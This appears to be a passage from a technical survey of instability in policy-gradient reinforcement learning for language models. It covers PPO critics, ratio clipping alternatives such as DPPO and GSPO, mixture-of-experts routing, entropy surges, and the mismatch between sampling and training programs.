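The critic's predictions also became flatter in FrozenLake, a small game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, so the problem is not specific to language. The flattening increased with grid size. Training the critic at only three widely spaced points in each answer reduced its errors by 11% to 36%, depending on the point, and improved the policy.

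*Start Classifying* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that a poor critic limits PPO's performance. It replaces the critic's squared-error loss with a classification loss and leaves the policy update unchanged. With this change, PPO did better on mathematics, tool use and search.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in the critic pretraining that Yuan and colleagues introduced. Before training, only 5% of the 35-billion-weight model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A critic pretrained only on the starting model's answers could easily learn to predict that long answers will be wrong. Pretraining on answers from models of different strengths gave better predictions early on and a better final policy, although the two critics also had different amounts of data.

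With these changes, Shen and colleagues got higher average scores than with a modern form of GRPO, using models of 1.5 to 397 billion weights. The largest model's average score rose from 85.1 to 87.3. Each training step took 27% to 40% longer, and they did not test how much the results vary between random seeds.

For two of the three models tested this way, the critic helped more when the model wrote only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group of answers to compare. At 35 billion weights, two methods without a critic improved and then declined, while the run with a critic kept most of its gains for 1,600 updates. One of those two methods comes from *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports stable training for 6,000 updates with a 1.5-billion-weight model and for 1,450 with a 30-billion-weight one. Those runs used different models and training data. In Shen and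 colleagues' tests, the *FlashREINFORCE* method also scored slightly higher than theirs on one of two 1.5-billion-weight models, averaging 30.4 against 29.8. It is therefore still unclear whether long runs of this kind need a critic.

### Where the collapse came from

PPO can collapse even without a learned reward. In ByteDance's runs, a program checked every answer, and PPO reached 5.6% accuracy on AIME. Changing the treatment of the critic and λ while keeping the same reward raised accuracy to 41.9%. GRPO, another policy-gradient method, reached 35.8% in the same tests, so these results don't suggest that policy gradients are bound to fail on long answers.

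One of the two causes, starting the critic from the reward model, was nonetheless a habit from RLHF. It is convenient when a project already has a reward model, and it does little harm when answers are short. Fudan's chat models ended up about as good whether or not the critic started from the reward model. In mathematics the habit was no longer justified, because the reward model had no other use.

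The other cause was the default λ of 0.95, which came from work on games and simulated robots. Rewards in those tasks usually arrive throughout an episode and add up to a noisy total, so this value reduces noise while still letting the critic learn from real outcomes. OpenAI's Dota 2 system used the same λ in games of about 20,000 steps, but it received rewards along the way, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem receives a reward only at the end.

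This supports the view that PPO's usual settings were poorly suited to language models, but the problem has more to do with late rewards than with language itself. Training a robot with λ = 0.95 should run into the same problem if its only reward came after thousands of steps.

The same combination may have contributed to some failures in RLHF, where initializing the critic from the reward model and setting λ to 0.95 were both common. In the collapse Lin and colleagues reported, answers also became shorter as the reward fell, and Cohere's PPO produced suspiciously short answers with Llama-7B. But answers in these chat experiments are at most a few hundred tokens long, so the effect should be weaker, and other causes could also shorten them. Repeating those runs with λ set to 1 and a pretrained critic would be a simple test.

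Over-optimisation can also occur with checked answers if PPO later relies on a learned estimate of them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes taking the critic from a PPO run on checked mathematics answers, freezing it, and using its predictions as the only reward for further training. The policy first became more accurate than one trained on the checked answers throughout, and then lost the gain. The reward involved no human preferences, but it was still learned, and the policy could exploit it.

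## Probability ratios in large vocabularies and mixture-of-experts models

Most large reasoning runs that dropped PPO's critic kept its probability ratio and clipping. Cohere's researchers had found that clipping almost never took effect, but their runs were short and used a KL penalty. As models grew larger and answers longer, several groups concluded that clipping restrains the wrong updates.

### One token stands in for the whole vocabulary

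Total variation measures how far the updated policy has moved from the one that wrote the samples. It is the share of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other:

D = ½ E[ |ρ − 1| ]

The average runs over all the tokens that the old policy might have sampled. PPO looks at |ρ − 1| for only the one token that it did sample. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this single reading is misleading in a large vocabulary, where most tokens are very unlikely. They give two examples:

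| Change in the sampled token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's response at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01, positive advantage | 100 | 0.0099 | Clips the token |
| 0.99 to 0.80, negative advantage | 0.808 | 0.19 | Does nothing |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, but PPO doesn't clip it because the clipping limit is a fixed percentage of the token's starting probability, here 20%. A token at 0.0001 can gain only 0.00002 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.99 can lose 0.198. A token that starts above 0.833 never reaches the upper limit, since a 20% rise would take it past 1.

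The strictness towards rare tokens can slow learning. When Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics with GRPO, it learned substantially faster once they switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1. In a related model with 4 billion weights, the tokens that GRPO clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which often begin a new step in the reasoning.

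Slow learning is not instability, however. Only the leniency towards likely tokens would explain a collapse, because it lets large changes through.

The paper proposes DPPO, which limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it blocks an update on a sampled token if the token's probability has already moved by more than δ in the direction indicated by the advantage. With δ at 0.15, it allows the first change in the table and blocks the second. This version tracks only the sampled token, but tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well made little difference.

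### Longer answers leave less room for error

Qi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much an update improves the average reward J:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − 2ξ T(T − 1) D²

L is the gain that the policy-gradient objective predicts, ξ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, and T is the maximum answer length in tokens. D is now the largest total variation at any point in any answer.

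The length matters because a change at token t leads to different text, and the policy has also changed at the T − t tokens that follow. L treats each token's change separately, as if the rest of the answer still came from the old policy. Summing T − t over all positions gives T(T − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later change, and each pair can add at most 4ξD² to L's error.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and D is 0.001, the penalty is about 0.02 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 200 for one of 10,000 tokens. A penalty of 200 makes the bound useless, because the average rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 2. Bringing the penalty back to 0.02 would require reducing D to 0.00001. The safe change per token therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the answer, but PPO's ε is usually the same for short and long answers.

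A second bound replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation along an answer. This penalty grows only linearly with length, and Qi and colleagues describe the bound as tighter for long answers. The bound can limit how much worse an update makes the policy, but it can never guarantee an improvement, because L can't exceed 2ξ times the same sum, so subtracting the penalty always leaves zero or less.

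Both bounds describe the worst case, in which all the small changes combine to lower the reward. They hold for any change to a policy, whichever algorithm made it, so they give a reason to expect more instability with longer answers under every policy-gradient method, not only those that use PPO's ratio. But the instability isn't inevitable, as OpenAI's long Dota 2 games showed.

### What happens without a limit

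Qi and colleagues compared methods on a test that a stable algorithm should pass. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so its accuracy on them should approach 100%. Each round used eight answers to each of 64 problems and made four updates.

A policy gradient that weighted tokens by the probability ratio without clipping improved at first and then collapsed. CISPO, a version that capped the weight at 3, collapsed early. Both failed despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. PPO-style clipping also failed when it measured the ratio against probabilities recomputed by the training program, a problem of mismatch between sampling and training.

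The team then looked for the smallest change that would stabilise the unclipped policy gradient. They found it was enough to block updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. When they raised that threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so these few updates caused nearly all the instability. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can corrupt what the model has learned.

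Ordinary clipping would also have blocked those updates. If a probability falls by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, far below PPO's lower limit of 0.8. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training needs some limit, as Zhang, Kim and colleagues also found, but it isn't evidence that PPO's limit lets the most harmful updates through.

Qi and colleagues compared the two limits more directly in larger runs, training on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five set-ups. Four used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, and one used an ordinary "dense" model with 8 billion. GRPO, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.27, finished behind DPPO in all five and collapsed in one, where the starting model had already been trained for reasoning. CISPO collapsed in another. DPPO remained stable in all five.

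DPPO probably did better because it left rare tokens alone, rather than because it was stricter with likely ones, at least in the four of five set-ups where the version that measures total variation used a δ of 0.2. At that value, this version never blocks a falling probability that GRPO would have let through, because a fall of more than 0.2 always takes the ratio below 0.8. For rising probabilities, it is stricter than GRPO only when a token starts between about 0.74 and 0.80. In nearly all other cases, it is looser.

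*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) tests another replacement for clipping that also improved stability, a limit on the KL divergence at every token. If an update moves a token's distribution too far, the method substitutes the closest distribution within the limit, and the token still contributes to the gradient. Keeping only the 5 to 10 most likely tokens usually preserves over 99.99% of the probability, which makes the calculation practical. TROLL raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and 7 to 18 on programming, and some models trained stably with it when clipping failed entirely.

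### When the experts change

In a mixture-of-experts model, an update can change which experts the router selects. Different weights then compute the probability of the same token, so its probability ratio can jump even if the policy as a whole has hardly changed.

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team found that in a 48-layer model with 30 billion weights, about 10% of the experts used for a given answer changed after each update. GRPO did not train normally on this model. The team also reports that GRPO's collapses in very large models were often irreversible, even when the team went back to an earlier copy of the model, adjusted the clipping limits, allowed longer answers or changed the prompts.

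*What Broke & Why* gives the same diagnosis for a more extreme example, its unmodified GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model, which failed at step 10 with a reward of −0.95.

The Qwen team's first remedy was routing replay. It records which experts the old policy used for each token and makes the updated policy use the same ones when computing the ratio, so both probabilities come from the same sub-networks. GRPO trained normally with routing replay, which is strong evidence that changes in routing were at least part of the problem. But replay takes extra memory and communication, and it may stop the model from making full use of its experts.

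Their second remedy, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = ( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T)

Here T is the length of the answer y. GSPO clips s, so it keeps or discards whole answers, and it gives every token in an answer the same weight.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues make a statistical argument for GSPO. Weighting by a ratio corrects for old samples only if the program averages over many samples from the same distribution. A policy-gradient run samples only one token at each position, so they regard the token ratios as mostly noise, which accumulates over a long answer.

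Averaging removes much of that noise. Suppose the log ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently by about 0.05. Their sum varies by about 1.6, so the ratio of the full probabilities typically changes by a factor of about five. The geometric mean of the token ratios varies by only about 0.16%. GSPO therefore needs much tighter clipping limits than GRPO, and the Qwen team set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, GSPO would almost never clip.

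GSPO trained stably without routing replay and learned faster than GRPO did with replay, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens. The team used it to train the Qwen3 models.

The weighting itself may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a mixture-of-experts model of the same size with GSPO's clipping, once with the weights and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found the same for GRPO's token weights in small models.

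GSPO doesn't correct the imbalance in Qi and colleagues' example either. If only one token's probability changes in an answer of 1,000 tokens, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives s = 1.0046, outside the limits, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives s = 0.9998, inside them. If the imbalance were the main cause of collapse, GSPO should have collapsed as well.

### Noise or bias?

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, offer a different explanation for GSPO's success. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics and tracked the gap between the sampling program's probabilities and the training program's. The gap often grows as training becomes unstable.

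Clipping gives some tokens a weight of zero. Those tokens are not a random selection, so the objective changes in a consistent direction:

clipped objective = intended objective + extra term

Training then optimizes the extra term too. Dong and colleagues call this "objective-level hacking", by analogy with a policy that exploits a flawed reward. Here the flaw is in how the algorithm weights the tokens, so it can occur even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

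They tested this idea in three ways:

- **Tighter clipping.** Lowering the upper limit from 1.28 to 1.24 and then to 1.20 made the gap grow faster. With GSPO it did not grow in this way.
- **Biased weights.** In GSPO runs, the team multiplied the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The gap began to grow again, faster with larger factors, and performance fell irreversibly. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the gap grow.
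- **Random weights.** Weights that varied at random around 1 caused no unusual growth.

The last two tests are evidence against the Qwen team's explanation that noise in the ratios leads to collapse, but they support GSPO itself because it weights all the tokens in an answer equally. The amount of clipping doesn't seem to be the problem, since GSPO clipped roughly 9% to 15% of tokens in these runs, while GRPO clipped less than 0.4%.

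This explanation also fits DPPO's results, since ratio clipping mostly affects rare tokens, which DPPO largely avoids clipping. But the first test does not show that training is safest with no clipping, because every run in it had some limit, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments policy-gradient training collapsed without one. Clipping seems both to restrain large changes and to skew the objective slightly.

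Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make a collapse irreversible. The gap is widest for rare tokens, so it distorts their weights most. The distorted weights change the model in ways that widen the gap further.

The theory doesn't assume a mixture of experts, and a much weaker version of the same pattern appeared in a dense model with 7 billion parameters. Over the same number of updates, the gap grew by about 2% in the dense model and 88% in the mixture-of-experts model. The two runs used different starting models and problems, so the architecture may not explain all of the difference.

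### Runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours

If larger models and longer runs alone made policy gradients unstable, the biggest experiments should be the least stable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a dense model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems that a program could check.

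The ScaleRL experiments began with a recipe close to GRPO, without a KL penalty, which became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, or just under two days on 80 GPUs. Three changes, each on its own, delayed the instability: adjusting the upper clipping limit extended training to about 5,000 GPU-hours, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer to about 6,000, and switching to CISPO to about 7,000. ScaleRL, which combines these and other changes, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps without collapsing. The experiments also used it to train a much larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout, for about 50,000 GPU-hours.

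The best warning sign was the share of answers cut off by the length limit. When this share was 10% to 15%, training usually deteriorated and did not recover by itself. Khatri and colleagues explain that cut-off answers reduce the number of useful samples in each batch. With ScaleRL, the share on the 8-billion-weight model stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout it stayed below 2%, so the larger model was more stable in this respect.

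GRPO-style clipping was sensitive to its settings even in runs that did not collapse. Changing the upper limit changed the level at which performance plateaued, so more training would not have closed the gap. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results.

GSPO was also insensitive to the exact values of its limits once Khatri and colleagues found the right scale, which was more than ten times as wide as the one the Qwen team published. But several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug and found none. The Qwen team's statement that GSPO "fundamentally resolves" the problem with changing experts may well be true, but mixture-of-experts models can evidently fail in other ways.

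The studies disagree most about CISPO. It was part of ScaleRL, the most durable recipe here, but collapsed in two of Qi and colleagues' comparisons. ScaleRL combined it with more precise arithmetic, larger batches, fresher samples and a rule that cut off overlong reasoning. When Khatri and colleagues put GRPO-style clipping back into ScaleRL, final performance was about the same, though training was less efficient. The choice of ratio rule apparently matters less when the rest of the system is well configured.

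The team also found that stable runs follow a predictable curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is its starting share, and A is the share it approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the rest.

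That prediction was easier than it sounds because, with fitted values of C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and was expected to reach 98% by 100,000. The close match mainly shows that nothing went wrong in the second half of training. The curve has no term for collapse, though a GRPO recipe in the same study became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

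*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs are too short to reach the plateau. It compares the curve with a simpler rule in which reward rises with the logarithm of compute, and both fit very well. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit. They varied more for programming and planning, which the paper attributes to noisy training.

### Pushing down likely tokens

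Other explanations are based on the shape of the loss. A language model gives every token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* proves that the loss in supervised fine-tuning is convex in the logits, meaning it never curves downwards. Gradients of such a loss point towards a good solution, and in supervised fine-tuning they shrink as the model gets closer. PPO's clipped loss is not convex in the logits.

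The trouble is clearest for tokens with a negative advantage A. Before clipping takes effect, the gradient for such a token's own logit has the size

|A| · π(1 − π) / π_old

Suppose that the advantage A is −1 and the token starts at a probability of 0.9. The gradient grows from 0.10 to 0.22 as the probability falls to 0.72, where PPO's clipping takes effect. It grows even though the loss is falling, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it would shrink.

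Removing the ratio does not solve this problem, because any policy gradient that penalises likely tokens has it. In REINFORCE, the corresponding gradient is |A|(1 − π), which rises from 0.10 to 0.28 over the same range and keeps rising towards |A| unless something stops it.

In the paper's example run, PPO's gradient norm was fairly steady for about 6,000 steps and then began to oscillate. Entropy surged and accuracy on mathematics fell. The paper's proposed fix, LCO, sets a target for each logit by adding A/β to its old value, where A is the advantage and β controls the strength of the change. It then trains the model to match the target, so the gradient shrinks as the model gets closer to the target.

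LCO's gradients stayed steady in the same test, and it usually gave better results. In most comparisons, however, it used a learned signal for every token in the vocabulary, which PPO and GRPO did not. In a fairer test, with an exact reward and a signal only for the sampled tokens, the best version of LCO solved 61.4% of a set of mathematics problems and GRPO solved 56.2%. The policies had at most 4 billion weights, so it is unclear whether LCO would help in the largest runs.

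Pushing down likely tokens also raises entropy. If a model chooses between two tokens, its entropy is 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when both are 0.5. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that entropy rose sharply whenever the reward collapsed. They trained two models with 4 billion weights on mathematics and question answering, with four updates per batch, and deliberately chose settings that led to collapse, which came after roughly 160 to 600 updates.

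They then estimated how much each token's update would change the entropy. When they removed the updates that would raise entropy most, training stayed stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed earlier than when they removed nothing, so the benefit can't be explained by fewer updates alone. This is better evidence than a correlation, although all the runs were fairly short.

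A sudden surge in entropy is a much stronger sign of collapse than a gradual fall. A gradual fall seems to be a normal part of training, although training can stall if entropy falls too far. Some papers treat falling entropy as the warning sign, including *What Broke & Why*, but entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' runs, even the stable ones. Two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at every step, yet one produced a much better model.

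The choice of clipping limits can make a model's entropy collapse or rise too high. When Qi and colleagues removed only the lower limit for rare tokens, the model learned quickly at first, but then its entropy collapsed and its reward dropped. GRPO with a raised upper limit had excessively high entropy in all five of their larger set-ups. Removing both limits for rare tokens worked best.

### How much of this is PPO's fault?

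Three of these problems come from the ratio and the clipping rule: the harsh treatment of rare tokens, the jumps in the ratio when a router picks different experts, and the sensitivity to the clipping limits. PPO and GRPO have these problems whether the reward is exact or learned, but methods that don't use token ratios avoid them.

The shrinking margin for error in long answers and the growing push against likely tokens affect policy gradients generally. PPO's clipping gives some protection against both problems, which may be why removing it did more harm than its flaws did. The instability from cut-off answers is unrelated to the probability ratio.

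None of these problems depends on human feedback, but Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a learned reward. They trained a chat model with 4 billion weights against a reward model with 8 billion. After 450 steps, DPPO had reached a score of 70.3 and GRPO 45.2. The DPPO model from step 150 had scored only 51.3, but it did better than later versions on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. DPPO's better limit on each update made it more efficient at raising the reward, but the policy still over-optimised that reward.

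## Runs in which the sampled and the trained model disagree

The clearest example of a collapse without clipping or a learned reward came from a small disagreement between the program that sampled the answers and the one that trained the model.

In an August 2025 blog post, Yao, Liu and colleagues named the problem the "rollout-training mismatch". They described it between vLLM, a program for sampling, and FSDP, one for training. With identical weights, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 where FSDP gave them 0. Later papers mostly call this the training-inference mismatch.

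With two programs, the policy-gradient update becomes

g = E_q[ A · ∇ log p ]

where q is the sampling program's policy and p is the training program's. Even REINFORCE, with one update on each fresh batch, is then learning from the answers of a slightly different policy.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

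In every layer, a language model adds up long lists of numbers using small GPU routines called kernels. Sampling and training programs use different kernels because their workloads differ, and these kernels may add in different orders. Even a single kernel may divide up a sum differently depending on how many answers it processes at once. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses with special kernels.

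The effect can be visible in ordinary use. Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

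Most disagreements are tiny, but a few are large. In one series of GRPO runs, the largest difference in log probability within a batch came close to 1, which means one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Mixture-of-experts models have more of these large disagreements, because a rounding difference can make the router choose another expert. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of the two programs. The differences stayed close to zero in a dense model, as expected from rounding alone, but had a long tail in a mixture-of-experts model. The tail grew heavier as the programs chose different experts in more layers.

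### REINFORCE with and without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests most directly whether this disagreement matters. Researchers at ByteDance built VeXact, a sampling program that uses the training program's model code and kernels and always adds numbers in the same order. Its probabilities match those computed in training with FSDP to the last bit.

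They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, on mathematics problems with checked answers. One run sampled with vLLM and the other with VeXact. Both used REINFORCE, with 512 problems per batch and answers of up to 20,480 tokens.

| Run | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
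| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then collapsed, while the VeXact run kept improving. Neither run had clipping, a critic or a reward model, so none of these can explain the difference. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact, so the problem is not limited to mixture-of-experts models.

Two earlier experiments had similar results. Thinking Machines trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics, and its reward collapsed at around step 318 when the sampling and training programs computed different probabilities and nothing corrected for the difference. Training went smoothly when the probabilities were identical. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a model with 1.7 billion weights reached a higher reward over 100 steps when the probabilities matched, although the run took 2.4 times as long.

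*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) found no meaningful gain from removing nearly all of the mismatch in a 35-billion-parameter model. But that run lasted only 50 steps, and the 30-billion-parameter run with vLLM was still improving at step 50 too.

### How a small disagreement builds up

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text written by people or by entirely different models, so it is odd that reinforcement learning should fail over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They split the average update at any point in an answer into two parts:

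E_q[ R ∇ log p ] = E_q[R] · E_q[∇ log p] + Cov_q( R, ∇ log p )

The covariance is the useful part, since it links particular tokens to higher or lower rewards. The product before it, which they call drift, depends only on the average reward. When the two policies are the same, E_q[∇ log p] is zero and the drift disappears. When they differ, the drift pulls the trained policy towards the sampling policy if the average reward is positive, and away from it if the average is negative.

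Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training program gives A a probability of 0.50, and the sampling program gives it 0.51. The gradient with respect to A's raw score is 0.5 whenever the sampler picks A and −0.5 whenever it picks B. On average, that comes to

0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01

So training raises the probability of A for no reason. Once the training program also gives A a probability of 0.51, it sends its new weights to the sampling program. If the sampling program still gives A slightly more probability than the training program does, it now gives A about 0.52, and training raises the probability again. This continues because the sampling program's probabilities change each time it receives new weights. If they were fixed, the trained model would match them and stop changing.

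Marek and Ryabinin tested this account by adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights. When they updated the sampler regularly, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, whose positive average causes the most drift. It was most stable when they subtracted the average reward of each group of answers. When they never updated the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, as in supervised fine-tuning.

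Subtracting a group's average shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage of a partly written answer is still positive when the answer is going well and negative when it already contains a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, cancels the drift directly by subtracting E_q[∇ log p] from the gradient of every sampled token.

A further experiment used the same 30-billion-weight model as the VeXact study, but made the sampler's arithmetic deliberately coarse. In the most extreme setting, score centering reached 30% accuracy on the training problems, the next best method reached 12%, and all the others ended below 5%. This is good evidence that drift can cause a collapse, because score centering targets little else.

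How often drift matters in ordinary runs is less clear. When Marek and Ryabinin made sampling only mildly coarse, even the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably for 800 steps. In the VeXact study, the same model collapsed soon after step 280 with a standard sampler. These results may not conflict, because Marek and Ryabinin used short answers and expect a mild mismatch to take more steps to harm training. They chose severe mismatches partly because they couldn't afford long runs.

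### Two ways to compute the old probability

The VeXact team also tested GRPO, which brings back the probability ratio and clipping. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with four updates per batch on the 1,460 mathematics problems that the DPPO team used.

The ratio needs the probability that the old policy gave to each sampled token, and with two programs there are two candidates. In *recomputation*, the training program works out the old probability itself. In *bypass*, it uses the number that the sampling program recorded. Neither was stable:

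| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovers, then drops to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | Falls to about 0.4 and does not drop to zero |

Recomputation fails because it leaves out the probabilities with which the tokens were sampled. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program gives it 0.10. The token appears twice as often as it would under the training program's policy, so each appearance should count half as much. With recomputation, the ratio at the first update is 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, so each appearance counts in full.

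With bypass, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, which is the right weight. But the clipping rule works as if a ratio this low meant that the policy had already moved a long way. If the advantage is negative and the lower limit is 0.8, PPO discards the token before the first update. Jiang relays a report from the company Fireworks about a run with the large open model GLM-5.2, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. In another run, where the sampled and the trained model gave identical probabilities, no tokens were clipped and training stayed stable.

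The VeXact team gives another reason for bypass to fail. The gradient comes from the training program, so it improves the probabilities that program computes, and the improvement may not carry over to the program that generates the answers. To check, they recomputed the probabilities of earlier answers after each of the first ten updates on a set of school mathematics problems. With vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction, rising despite a negative advantage or falling despite a positive one, while none had with VeXact.

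The 17.3% figure may overstate the harm, because it counts tokens regardless of how far their probabilities moved. Early updates change most probabilities only slightly, so a rounding difference could reverse the sign of a change too small to matter. The figure of zero for VeXact is also surprising, because tokens share weights, and an update for one can push another the wrong way even when the programs agree.

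The usual monitoring would have missed the early trouble with recomputation. For the first 700 steps, the estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies stayed nearly flat while the reward was already falling. That estimate uses only the training program's probabilities. The team found the mismatch by comparing how tokens contributed to the loss under each program's old probabilities. The contributions of tokens with negative advantages shifted most.

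### Correcting for the mismatch

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

k = p_old / q

where p_old is the training program's old probability and q is the sampling program's. In the example above, k is 0.5. Multiplying it by the recomputed ratio of 1 gives the right weight, and clipping can still measure only how far the policy has moved.

Full correction is right on average for the choice of each token, but it can be extremely noisy. Yu and colleagues show that k depends on the training program's probability for the token and on ε, the difference between the two programs' log odds:

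k = p_old + (1 − p_old) · e^ε

When the two models disagree so that e^ε is 2.7, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 1.02, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 2.7. In a mixture-of-experts model after training, e^ε averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens could dominate an update.

Yao and colleagues therefore capped the weight, a method called truncated importance sampling (TIS). The workshop paper that followed, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that TIS stabilised training even with a much coarser sampler. But any cap reintroduces some of the bias. With a cap of 2, TIS would reduce the second weight in the example and leave the first unchanged, so most of the bias falls on unlikely tokens, as with PPO's clipping. Yu and colleagues suggest a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p_old), which tightens as the token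 becomes more likely. Here λ is a setting unrelated to the λ in GAE. This cap had the best average score on each of the three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

VeXact compared corrections with a run that had no mismatch. The correction that came closest to that run combined TIS, with a cap of 2, and a rule that discards a whole answer if the two programs disagree about it too much. It worked less well to discard answers based on how far the policy had moved since they were sampled.

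Other teams disagree about how reliable these corrections are. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that TIS only delayed the collapse of GRPO. Discarding whole answers kept training stable, but the model learned slowly. However, *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that TIS on single tokens was the only correction that prevented a collapse in its test, and most of the others ended up worse than the uncorrected run. Thinking Machines had no trouble with a corrected run. The best correction seems to depend on the model, the length of the run and the thresholds.

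### More precise numbers

Qi and colleagues preferred to reduce the mismatch itself. Most large models use BF16, a 16-bit number format with 8 bits for a number's size (the exponent) and 7 for its digits. FP16, an older format, uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the digits. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 rounds eight times more finely.

BF16 became popular because it can store much smaller and larger numbers than FP16. FP16 can't store numbers above about 65,000 and rounds very small gradients to zero, so programs multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model's numbers have usually settled into a reasonable range during pretraining, so FP16's extra digits matter more than BF16's extra range.

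Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Qi and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the same 1,460 problems, using two separate code libraries:

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84%, then collapse |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82% and 88%, then collapse |
| GRPO, discarding mismatched answers | BF16 | 95%, stable but slow |
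| Policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99%, stable |

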